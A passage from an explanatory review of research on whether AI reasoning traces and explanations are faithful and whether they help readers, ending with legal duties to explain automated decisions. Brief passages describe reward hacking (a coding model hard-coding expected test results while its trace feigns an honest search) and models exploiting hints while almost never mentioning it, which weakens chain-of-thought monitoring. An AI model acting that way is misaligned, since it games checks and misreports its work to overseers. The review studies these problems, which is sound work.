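| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
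| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains steps that matter, such as GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews. They call reasoning "scaffolding" if writing the steps improves accuracy but removing any one of them changes little, and "genuine" if the steps both improve accuracy and matter individually. They attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

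The label "decorative" is too harsh for some of these cases. GPT-5.4 gave five reasons for answering "negative" about a review that calls a film "very, very slow", and each reason was enough on its own. A person with five good reasons would also keep the same opinion after losing one. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, three models whose reasoning had looked decorative changed their answers after 28 to 35 percent of the removals.

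The scores at the other extreme are suspicious. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed after seeing a single step would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched only 1.6 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that it often gave no usable answer to the shortened text, which would also inflate its necessity score. The same problem affects Kimi-K2.5. It got none of the reviews right when asked to answer in one word, and Basu and Chakraborty therefore describe it as unable to function without written reasoning. They tried three wordings to rule out a formatting problem, but random guessing would have got about half the reviews right, so a score of zero suggests that the problem remained.

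The test also uses only the text that the developer's system returns. OpenAI and Anthropic don't return raw reasoning traces, so for their models the removed steps must have come from reasoning written for the user. GPT-5.4 could score low on this test and still depend heavily on a hidden trace.

### Following the information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask which route the information takes from the prompt, P, to the answer, A. It can pass through the trace, C, or go straight from P to A. They set three requirements for a faithful trace:

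- It is sufficient if someone who reads only the trace can predict the answer. In terms of entropy, H(A | C) is low.
- It is complete if the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the trace is known, so that I(P; A | C) is close to 0. Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

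A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. If a model copies answer B from a hint and then writes a convincing argument for B, a reader can predict the answer from the trace, but the model did not need the trace to choose B.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to a separate model and compute how uncertain that model is about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they calculate how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token, then add up the responses separately for the prompt, the trace and the answer's own earlier words. If these totals are 20, 70 and 10, the prompt's share, called the direct share, is 0.2 and the trace's share is 0.7. A lower direct share suggests that the trace is more complete, and a higher trace share suggests that it is more necessary.

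They checked the measures on two models that had taken a hint test. According to four judging models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4 percent of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B acknowledged 54.3 percent. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency and response measures. But DeepSeek's trace scored as more necessary on a third kind of measure, which blocks the model's access to the trace and records how far the answer probabilities shift. With only two models, a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly, so this check is better at exposing bad measures than at confirming good ones.

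A trace can be complete even when some information passes directly from the prompt to the answer. Suppose the trace ends with "the answer is 1410" and the prompt lists 1410 as option C. The model has to consult the prompt to write the letter C, even though the trace omits none of the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also used the idea in training. One method blocked the direct route from prompt to answer during updates, so the model had to learn through the trace. They report that this made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. One such shortcut is storing the expected test results in a table, which a coding model might do while its trace describes an honest search for the bug.

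In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps in a reasoning trace logically support each step, then measure which ones the model relied on to produce it. If a model draws 10 bits of information from earlier steps and 2 of those bits come from steps that offer no logical support, its unfaithfulness score is 2/10 = 0.2. Higher scores were associated with greater uncertainty about the answer but had no consistent relation to whether it was right.

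By contrast, Shen and colleagues' experts labelled 52 percent of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those with right answers. The two studies define unfaithfulness differently. The experts counted broken logic as a sign of it, and broken logic often leads to wrong answers even when the trace accurately records what went wrong. But both studies found many correct answers with unfaithful reasoning, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the explanation is true.

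### Which steps look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell from the text of a long reasoning trace which part decided the answer. They used language models as the readers, not people.

To find out how much a step mattered, Du and colleagues restarted the model many times from just before the step and again from just after it. They then compared how often it reached its original answer:

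importance of a step = share reaching the answer after it − share reaching it before

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking sentences. In the first, it wondered whether it had set up the problem wrongly, which did not change the chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, it wondered whether the coordinates of point A were wrong, which led it to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent, an importance of 0.42. With 50 restarts at each point, those figures would mean that 26 and 47 restarts reached that answer.

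Steps that clearly changed the chance by more than 0.1 were rare, making up 1.8 percent of steps for the main model tested, Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

Judges trained on the task did better, mainly on wrong answers. When they picked the half percent of steps they considered most important, 55 to 60 percent of their picks mattered if the answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent if it was right. They may have done better on wrong answers partly because the decisive step was often the one where the model announced its answer, which is easy to spot. The turning points in successful reasoning, which a student or an auditor would most like to find, were much harder to identify.

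A step can be useful even if this measure rates it unimportant. If a model works out a logical expression correctly on every attempt, no single step raises its chance of success, although it may need all of them. The measure therefore identifies where the outcome was still uncertain, while removing steps shows which text the answer depends on. Du and colleagues tested small models, mostly on mathematics, so their figures may not apply to the largest models or to office work.

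### Two defences of reasoning traces

Hint tests may make traces look less faithful than they are, because a model can follow a hint without reasoning. If the hint is that a professor chose B, the model only has to copy the letter. According to Du and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a calculation is too long for the model to do in one go, it has to write down the intermediate results, and a false trace would make the answer wrong.

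One of Du and colleagues' experiments fits this argument. They gave a model stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of the traces contained at least one step that changed the likely answer. With a hint, only 15 percent did, because the answer was nearly certain from the start. Hint tests therefore examine traces when their steps are least likely to change the answer, and rates from these tests shouldn't be applied to a long proof or a hard debugging job.

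The sales report falls between these cases. An agent that adds up thousands of orders needs to keep track of its work, so its trace is probably a fair guide to the sums. But choosing fiscal quarters takes no calculation, and the manager needs that decision explained most.

The second defence is that an omitted hint doesn't make the rest of the trace false. An acknowledgement rate of 70 percent means that traces omitted the planted hint in 30 percent of the cases where it influenced the model. The rate doesn't measure how many of the statements in a trace are untrue. A trace can omit that the agent copied the layout of the first file it opened and still correctly record that the agent excluded cancelled orders. An incomplete trace may be good enough for spotting signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring traces can be far more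 effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

That defence is weakest where training rewards the shortcut. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for a higher reward, the models mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2 percent of the time. A monitor that relied on the trace would have missed nearly all these cases.

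### Summaries and later explanations

All of these tests examine raw traces or reasoning in the visible answer, but people who use Claude, GPT or Gemini usually see at most a summary of the reasoning. If traces acknowledge a decisive influence 70 percent of the time and the summarizing model keeps 80 percent of those acknowledgements (an invented figure), users learn of the influence in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of cases. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but these may not include the influence that mattered.

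Researchers could measure this loss with an open model by running a hint test, having a second model summarize the traces, and counting how many acknowledgements of the hint remain in the summaries. With a closed model, outsiders can check whether the summary mentions the hint, but if it doesn't, they can't tell whether the trace did, because only the developer has the trace.

Explanations that a user requests after the answer would need a separate test. A researcher could plant a hint and, after the model answers, ask why it chose that answer, once with the reasoning trace still available to it and once without. The same method could check the reasons an agent gives for asking a question. But it shows only whether a model reports an influence that the researcher planted, and in ordinary work nobody knows the real cause in advance.

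## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Researchers test whether an explanation helps its reader by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept. Ye and Johnson's auditors found advice more acceptable when it came with an explanation, which is an improvement only if the advice was right.

### Persuading readers and helping them

Suppose people who see only an AI system's answers accept 70 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. If adding an explanation raises those figures to 80 and 60 percent, it has persuaded people to accept more answers, but the gap is unchanged and they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it instead raises acceptance of right answers to 80 percent and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 40 percent, the gap doubles to 40 points because the explanation has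 helped people tell them apart.

A reader's overall accuracy can hide this distinction:

accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × (1 − W)

Here r is the share of the system's answers that are right, A is the acceptance rate for right answers and W is the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, the persuasive explanation raises people's accuracy from 66 to 72 percent, but only because most of the extra answers they accept are right. If the system is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 60 percent. This is one reason to test people with a system that makes far more mistakes than would be tolerable in practice.

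People who agree with the AI might also have chosen the same answer without it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which had people decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Comparing the two decisions allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switched to the right answer when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Someone who switches to the right answer in 28 of 40 cases of the first kind scores 0.7 for relative AI reliance, and if they keep their answer in 12 of 20 cases of the second kind, they score 0.6 for relative self-reliance. However, committing to an answer first may change how people read the advice, and few people do so before they open a chatbot.

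### Hiring with a fact the AI lacked

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions and then predicted whether each new candidate would get the job. For the first 20 candidates, they saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The formula that determined the true outcomes gave personality fit a weight of 1.5, experience 1.2 and education 1.

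The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the personality rating, and the researchers told participants this. Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw the words "AI is thinking" in place of any reasoning. Another group saw a single line of argument leading to the recommendation, and a third group saw three.

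| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, before the private fact | Agreement with the AI, with the private fact | Gain in accuracy from the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups used their private knowledge, but people used theirs less if they saw reasoning. Chen and colleagues had set the weights so that people would do worse than the AI when they lacked the personality rating and better when they had it. Relying on the AI was therefore sensible for the first 20 candidates and a mistake for many of the next 20. The length of the reasoning barely affected agreement.

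Overall agreement counts agreement with both right and wrong recommendations, so the smaller gain in accuracy is better evidence of overreliance. Even that slightly overstates the harm, because the gain is measured from accuracy on the first 20 candidates, where seeing the reasoning had already made people a little more accurate. If it had raised their accuracy there by one point (an invented figure), the group with extensive reasoning would have finished 2.2 points behind the group with none, instead of 3.2.

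The sales manager could make the same mistake. A manager who knows the report is for a lender might accept a fluent argument for fiscal quarters, although the agent had no information about the lender. An interactive system could avoid this by asking for the missing fact. Chen and colleagues leave that design to future experiments and point out that it works only if users realise they have information the system lacks.

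### Five ways of presenting an answer

People often cannot check an answer against their own knowledge and can judge it only by what the system shows them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation with high-school graduates and questions from the advanced entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves.

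Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

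| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

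In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanation and the fewest with the two-sided one. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widened as much as it did with the two-sided explanation. That is an improvement, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation made people better judges, and that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them.

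The last column shows the paper's own measure of false trust, which is highest for people who saw no explanation. This contradicts the paper's statement that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same background. The measure also falls whenever people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, so it does not reliably show how often people accept wrong answers.

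The paper also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were right, these give a second estimate of W:

W = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579, or about 55 percent. The same calculation gives 53 percent for the answer alone, 58 percent for the one-sided explanation and 47 percent for the two-sided one. The trace now looks slightly worse than no explanation, when before it looked slightly better, so it's unclear from the paper's figures whether traces make people accept more mistakes.

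The experiment is too small to show that differences of this size are real. The two-sided explanation beat the bare answer by 7 points and beat the one-sided explanation by 11, but with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each condition, a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The true margin is wider, because each person contributed four of those judgments and some people accept nearly everything. The result for two-sided explanations is still a good reason to run a larger trial.

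When people rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. Confused traces more often led to wrong answers, so readers who were put off by them often had good reason.

### Flaws that readers miss

That warning sign disappears if the flawed reasoning reads smoothly. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used moral situations, each shown in a picture with a short text. They planted single errors in otherwise sound reasoning about these situations, then gave 800 people one example each and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

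People reported an error in 69.0 percent of the examples with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the examples that had none. A missing step raised the rate by only about 24 percentage points, less than half as much as a contradiction did. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they can notice a missing step only by thinking of what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

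Omissions were also the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models. This makes the hint test results more worrying, because those tests check for influences that the trace leaves out, and omissions are the kind of flaw readers are least likely to spot.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported errors in 50.4 percent of examples with hedged wording such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5 percent of those with confident wording such as "it is evident that". These rates appear to include examples without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for missing steps. Tone had almost no effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

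People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 given for sound reasoning. Those who caught an error rated it at 1.99. This fits the idea that people trust flawed reasoning because they haven't noticed the flaw, but people who already distrust the system may also look harder for mistakes.

Long traces also take effort to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had groups of 25 people rate different accounts of how a model answered questions about dates and events. Raw DeepSeek-R1 traces scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether readers could follow each step without confusion, while summaries of them scored 4.54 and short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts scored 4.84. The raw traces also scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for the summaries.

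Yet three of the four smaller models that Bhambri and colleagues tested performed best when trained on the raw traces. The researchers collected only ratings from their readers, so the study can't show whether readers of the clearer versions would have caught more mistakes.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers measured agreement with the right answers and recovery from the wrong ones, which required a student to both reject the AI's answer and find the correct one.

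| Shown to the student | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanation improved both measures, so it did more than persuade. Only the students who saw it beat the AI's own 60 percent. With 20 students in each group, the recovery rates amount to 38 successes out of 80 with the explanation and 22 out of 80 without. That is a large difference, although the paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying error. Even with the explanation, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

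Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answers after each. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent, while their confidence hardly changed. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but their accuracy did not improve further, at 48.8 percent.

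In a separate trial with 100 students, those who read a verbal explanation recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's mistakes on the puzzles, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Explanations worked better on the verbal logic problems than on the visual puzzles, but the experiments can't isolate the cause. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed together. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved only 10 of 16 puzzles in a preliminary check and sometimes needed help counting the shapes. The logic explanations came from a much stronger model.

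### When an answer is cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose a more general account. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier. In its simplest form, the account predicts that a person will check when

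w × B > k

where w is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the benefit of ending up with the right answer, and k is the effort of checking. This resembles the calculation an agent makes when it decides whether to ask a question, except that the user now makes it.

Five studies with 731 people tested whether highlighting an AI's proposed route through a maze changed how often people accepted its wrong suggestions. The AI suggested which of four exits led out, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route highlighted on the maze. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, where solving the maze alone is slow but following a highlighted route is quick, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

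Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a benefit on medium mazes but didn't find one. Their other results fit the account better. When they gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which readers had to trace themselves, people accepted as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. When they raised the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. If a check always leads to the right exit, it is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

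Whenever the AI was wrong about a maze, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would see the mistake. In one version the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Ordinary explanations lack this feature, and a language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no error that is as easy to see. Readers therefore need explanations that take little effort to check and that also reveal any mistake in the answer.

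With that addition, the account fits most of the other experiments. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, a reader has to match words to shapes, much as with the written maze directions. A logic question and its explanation are both text, so the reader can compare them directly. The expert explanations in Cohen and colleagues' study came from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations had not reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that those explanations were too complicated for such hard questions. The students rated GPT-5's explanations clearer than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5) and recovered from more mistakes with them. The account predicts this result, although clarity ratings are only a rough measure of effort.

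Effort explains the hiring experiment less well. Participants could not learn from the AI's reasoning how much a missing personality rating mattered, so reading it did not help them check the recommendation. If effort were the only factor, they should have ignored the reasoning and agreed with the AI as often as before, but they agreed more often. Effort can explain why an explanation fails to help, but not why it sometimes does harm. Readers may take the presence of reasoning as a sign of competence, and a list of maze directions probably doesn't give that impression.

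For the sales report, the account favours a note listing the months in each column over a paragraph on why fiscal quarters are usual.

### Comparing remedies

A two-sided explanation gives reasons for and against an answer, so readers see possible flaws they would otherwise have to think of themselves. But it also gives reasons against right answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often with the two-sided explanation than with the trace, and their acceptance of right answers fell by about the same amount. If those differences held for a system that is right nine times in ten, the two-sided explanation would lead people to accept 0.7 fewer wrong answers and reject 6.6 more right ones per 100 answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may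 be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for a restaurant recommendation.

A related remedy is to show people two competing answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People had mostly learned the model's answer and had not become much better at correcting its mistakes.

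In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, even compared with having no explanation, though only three explanations in the experiment did so.

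How sources help is less clear, because people rarely open them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on links 10 to 28 percent of the time. In their own fact-checking study, they put two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, one click away. Of the 208 participants, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

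This fits the account based on the effort of checking, because having the evidence at hand makes checking easier. Participants still used the AI's verdict for 35.7 percent of the claims it got wrong, compared with 73.4 percent of those it got right. Since everyone had the evidence, the study can't show how much difference it made, but it does show that explanations can draw readers' attention away from the evidence. Among people who got no real explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who got one. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts, so reading less evidence did not clearly hurt them here.

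The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants then judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. Readers who do this could be more likely to believe a wrong answer if it includes statistics.

Making people decide first is one of a group of methods called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they can rely on the AI. Raees and Papangelis list these methods among the few remedies with positive results, whereas several kinds of explanation had no effect. However, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept right advice as well as wrong advice, and that people did best with the designs they liked least. In the hiring experiment, everyone decided first, and showing the reasoning still raised agreement. Deciding first may have lowered agreement overall, but the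 experiment could not test this because no group skipped that step.

Deciding first also takes effort, because the user has to do the job before seeing the AI's attempt. An agent can reduce that effort by having the user decide only the point in doubt. For example, it could ask the sales manager to choose between calendar and fiscal quarters before showing a table. This is in effect a clarifying question, asked before the agent's reasoning can influence the answer.

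### From the laboratory to ordinary work

These experiments are better at comparing explanations than at predicting how many mistakes people will accept at work. The AI was wrong on 40 percent of the law-school questions and half of the engineering ones, so participants had reason to stay alert. Someone whose assistant has been right for weeks may check its answers much less closely. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used people without relevant expertise and that seven used a simulated AI. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might rely on the AI less because they trust their own knowledge more, or rely on it more because the jargon of their field impresses them.

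Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not check by other means, which isolates the effect of the explanation. Their results apply best to people who also can't check the answer, such as a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug. A programmer who can run the code depends much less on what the model writes about it. The mazes resemble the programmer's case, because a route through a wall, like a failed test, reveals the mistake however convincing the explanation sounds.

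The hiring experiment probably made private knowledge easier to use than it is in an office. Participants received the crucial fact as a number from 1 to 5, practised using it, and were told that the AI didn't have it. A real manager may have only a vague sense that something is wrong with a candidate, and no idea what information the AI has. Participants also received no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to rely less on the AI after its advice turns out to be wrong.

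Park and colleagues asked every participant whether the reasoning contained an error. Few people ask themselves this when they read a chatbot's answer, so readers may miss more errors in ordinary use than they did in the study. On the other hand, each participant saw only one example and so could not learn what this system's mistakes look like.

In early trials by Warren and colleagues, participants read the evidence and ignored the system. To steer people towards the AI, the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. Participants still had several minutes and two short documents for each decision. Someone supervising several agents, whose output would take more than a working week to read, can't give each answer that much attention.

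Readers' ratings are the easiest evidence to collect from a product in daily use, but they can mislead. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, in 83 percent of responses, although a different model had written it after the answer existed. They rated the trace helpful least often, in 56.5 percent. A company that chose between the designs by these ratings would pick the one-sided explanation, with which people accepted the most wrong answers.

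## What users and laws require of an explanation

Those ratings show that people can ask for an explanation that does not help them, but designers and legislators still have to decide which questions an explanation should answer. That depends on who needs it. The sales manager uses an AI system and can throw away its table. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's system did not choose the system, may never see its output and cannot overrule it. Most surveys are of users like the manager, while most laws protect people like the applicant.

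### What people ask for

Users of the same tool can want different amounts of explanation. *Context, Credibility, and Control* (2025) surveyed people about AI fact-checking tools and found that 46.9 percent preferred a direct label of true or false, while 40.6 percent preferred reasoning with context and other points of view. The paper treats the second figure as a sign of demand for tools that make people think, although more people preferred the label. The percentages match 15 and 13 people out of 32, and if the sample was that small, the groups differed by only two people. A tool could suit both groups by showing the label and putting the reasoning one click away.

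*Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked potential users of recommender systems more broadly what is important to them when a system uses AI to adapt to each person, for example by analysing their clicks. The researchers were collecting requirements for a dashboard that did not exist yet, so respondents had to imagine how much detail they would read. But unlike the 1981 survey of physicians, the questionnaire had items based on conflicts between design principles, which can make respondents consider what they would give up.

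Some users may want to know the assistant's instructions more than its reasoning. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) showed 109 people examples of system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot, and asked what they wanted developers to disclose and what they wanted to control themselves. If a system prompt told the sales agent to avoid asking questions, that instruction would explain the agent's guess about the quarters better than any description of how companies divide their year.

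Professionals often have to explain a result to someone else. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) reports interviews with medical experts, each about 45 minutes long, that followed an online study of AI-generated explanations. The researchers asked whether the experts would rely on such an explanation to present a case to a colleague, and how to improve it. The interviews also covered explanations that the doctor and the system build together. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands offered a simple version of this.

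How much detail people need about a decision that affects them may depend on the stakes. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what experts said when questioned and interviewed about explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Two themes in their answers were whether a more serious outcome calls for more information, and whether people need to know how a system works in general, why it produced a particular decision, or both.

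*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair when they got clear, individual reasons for it, whether a person or a machine had made it. A bank could therefore make even its bad decisions seem fairer by giving such reasons.

### Why this result and not another

Tim Miller's 2019 review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, concluded that "why" questions are usually contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened normally wants to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. Every event has far more causes than people want to hear, and the foil narrows them down to the ones that made the difference.

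Users often leave the foil (the alternative they expected) unstated, so the same question can need different answers. If the sales manager expected calendar quarters and asks "Why fiscal quarters?", the answer concerns last year's reports. If the manager expected months, the answer is that the request was for quarters.

A loan refusal shows how much this matters. Suppose a lender scores applicants with an invented rule and accepts anyone who reaches 60:

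score = 2 × income − 4 × debt + 5 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and two years in the job scores 80 − 40 + 10 = 50, so the lender refuses the loan.

A list of reasoning steps would report that the system read the form, doubled the income, subtracted four times the debt, added 10 and found the total too low. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result: "With 5,000 more in income you would have been accepted." If *x* stands for the applicant's details and *f* for the lender's rule, the explanation gives a change *d*, preferably a small one, such that

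f(x) = refuse, but f(x + d) = accept

The steps show how the system reached 50, while the counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for this applicant to get the loan. An applicant can act on the counterfactual without understanding the rule. There is usually more than one counterfactual. Here, 2,500 less debt or two more years in the job would also have been enough, and the most useful of the three depends on what the applicant can change. The foil may also be another person. If a colleague with the same income and years in the job got the loan with debts of only 5,000, the answer to "Why not me?" is that the applicant has more debt.

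A counterfactual can be true and still omit something important. Suppose the lender also subtracts 10 points for living in a certain district, and our applicant would have scored 60 without that penalty. "With 5,000 more in income" remains correct, but the applicant learns nothing about the penalty. Similarly, if the applicant earns 45,000 and the lender recorded 40,000, the applicant can spot the error only if the explanation includes the recorded figure.

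Anyone with access to the system can test a counterfactual by changing the income and running the application again. A language model may give different answers to the same application, so the tester should run the changed application many times. If 55 of 100 runs end in acceptance, "you would have been accepted" is too strong.

### Who must explain what

The main legal duties concern decisions about people, and they differ in what they cover and when they start.

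| Law | Who can claim | What the organisation must provide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | People subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force since August, but with little practical reach before December 2027 |
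| US Regulation B | People refused credit | The specific main reasons | In force |
| California privacy rules | Consumers facing significant automated decisions | Notice, a chance to opt out, and access to information | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Consumers who get a bad outcome that the technology influenced | A plain-language description, then correction and human review on request | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

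Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds the right to information about the logic behind the decision. Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71, part of the law's introduction, so whether people had a right to one was open to dispute.

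### The €10 phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had scored her, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score she received showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

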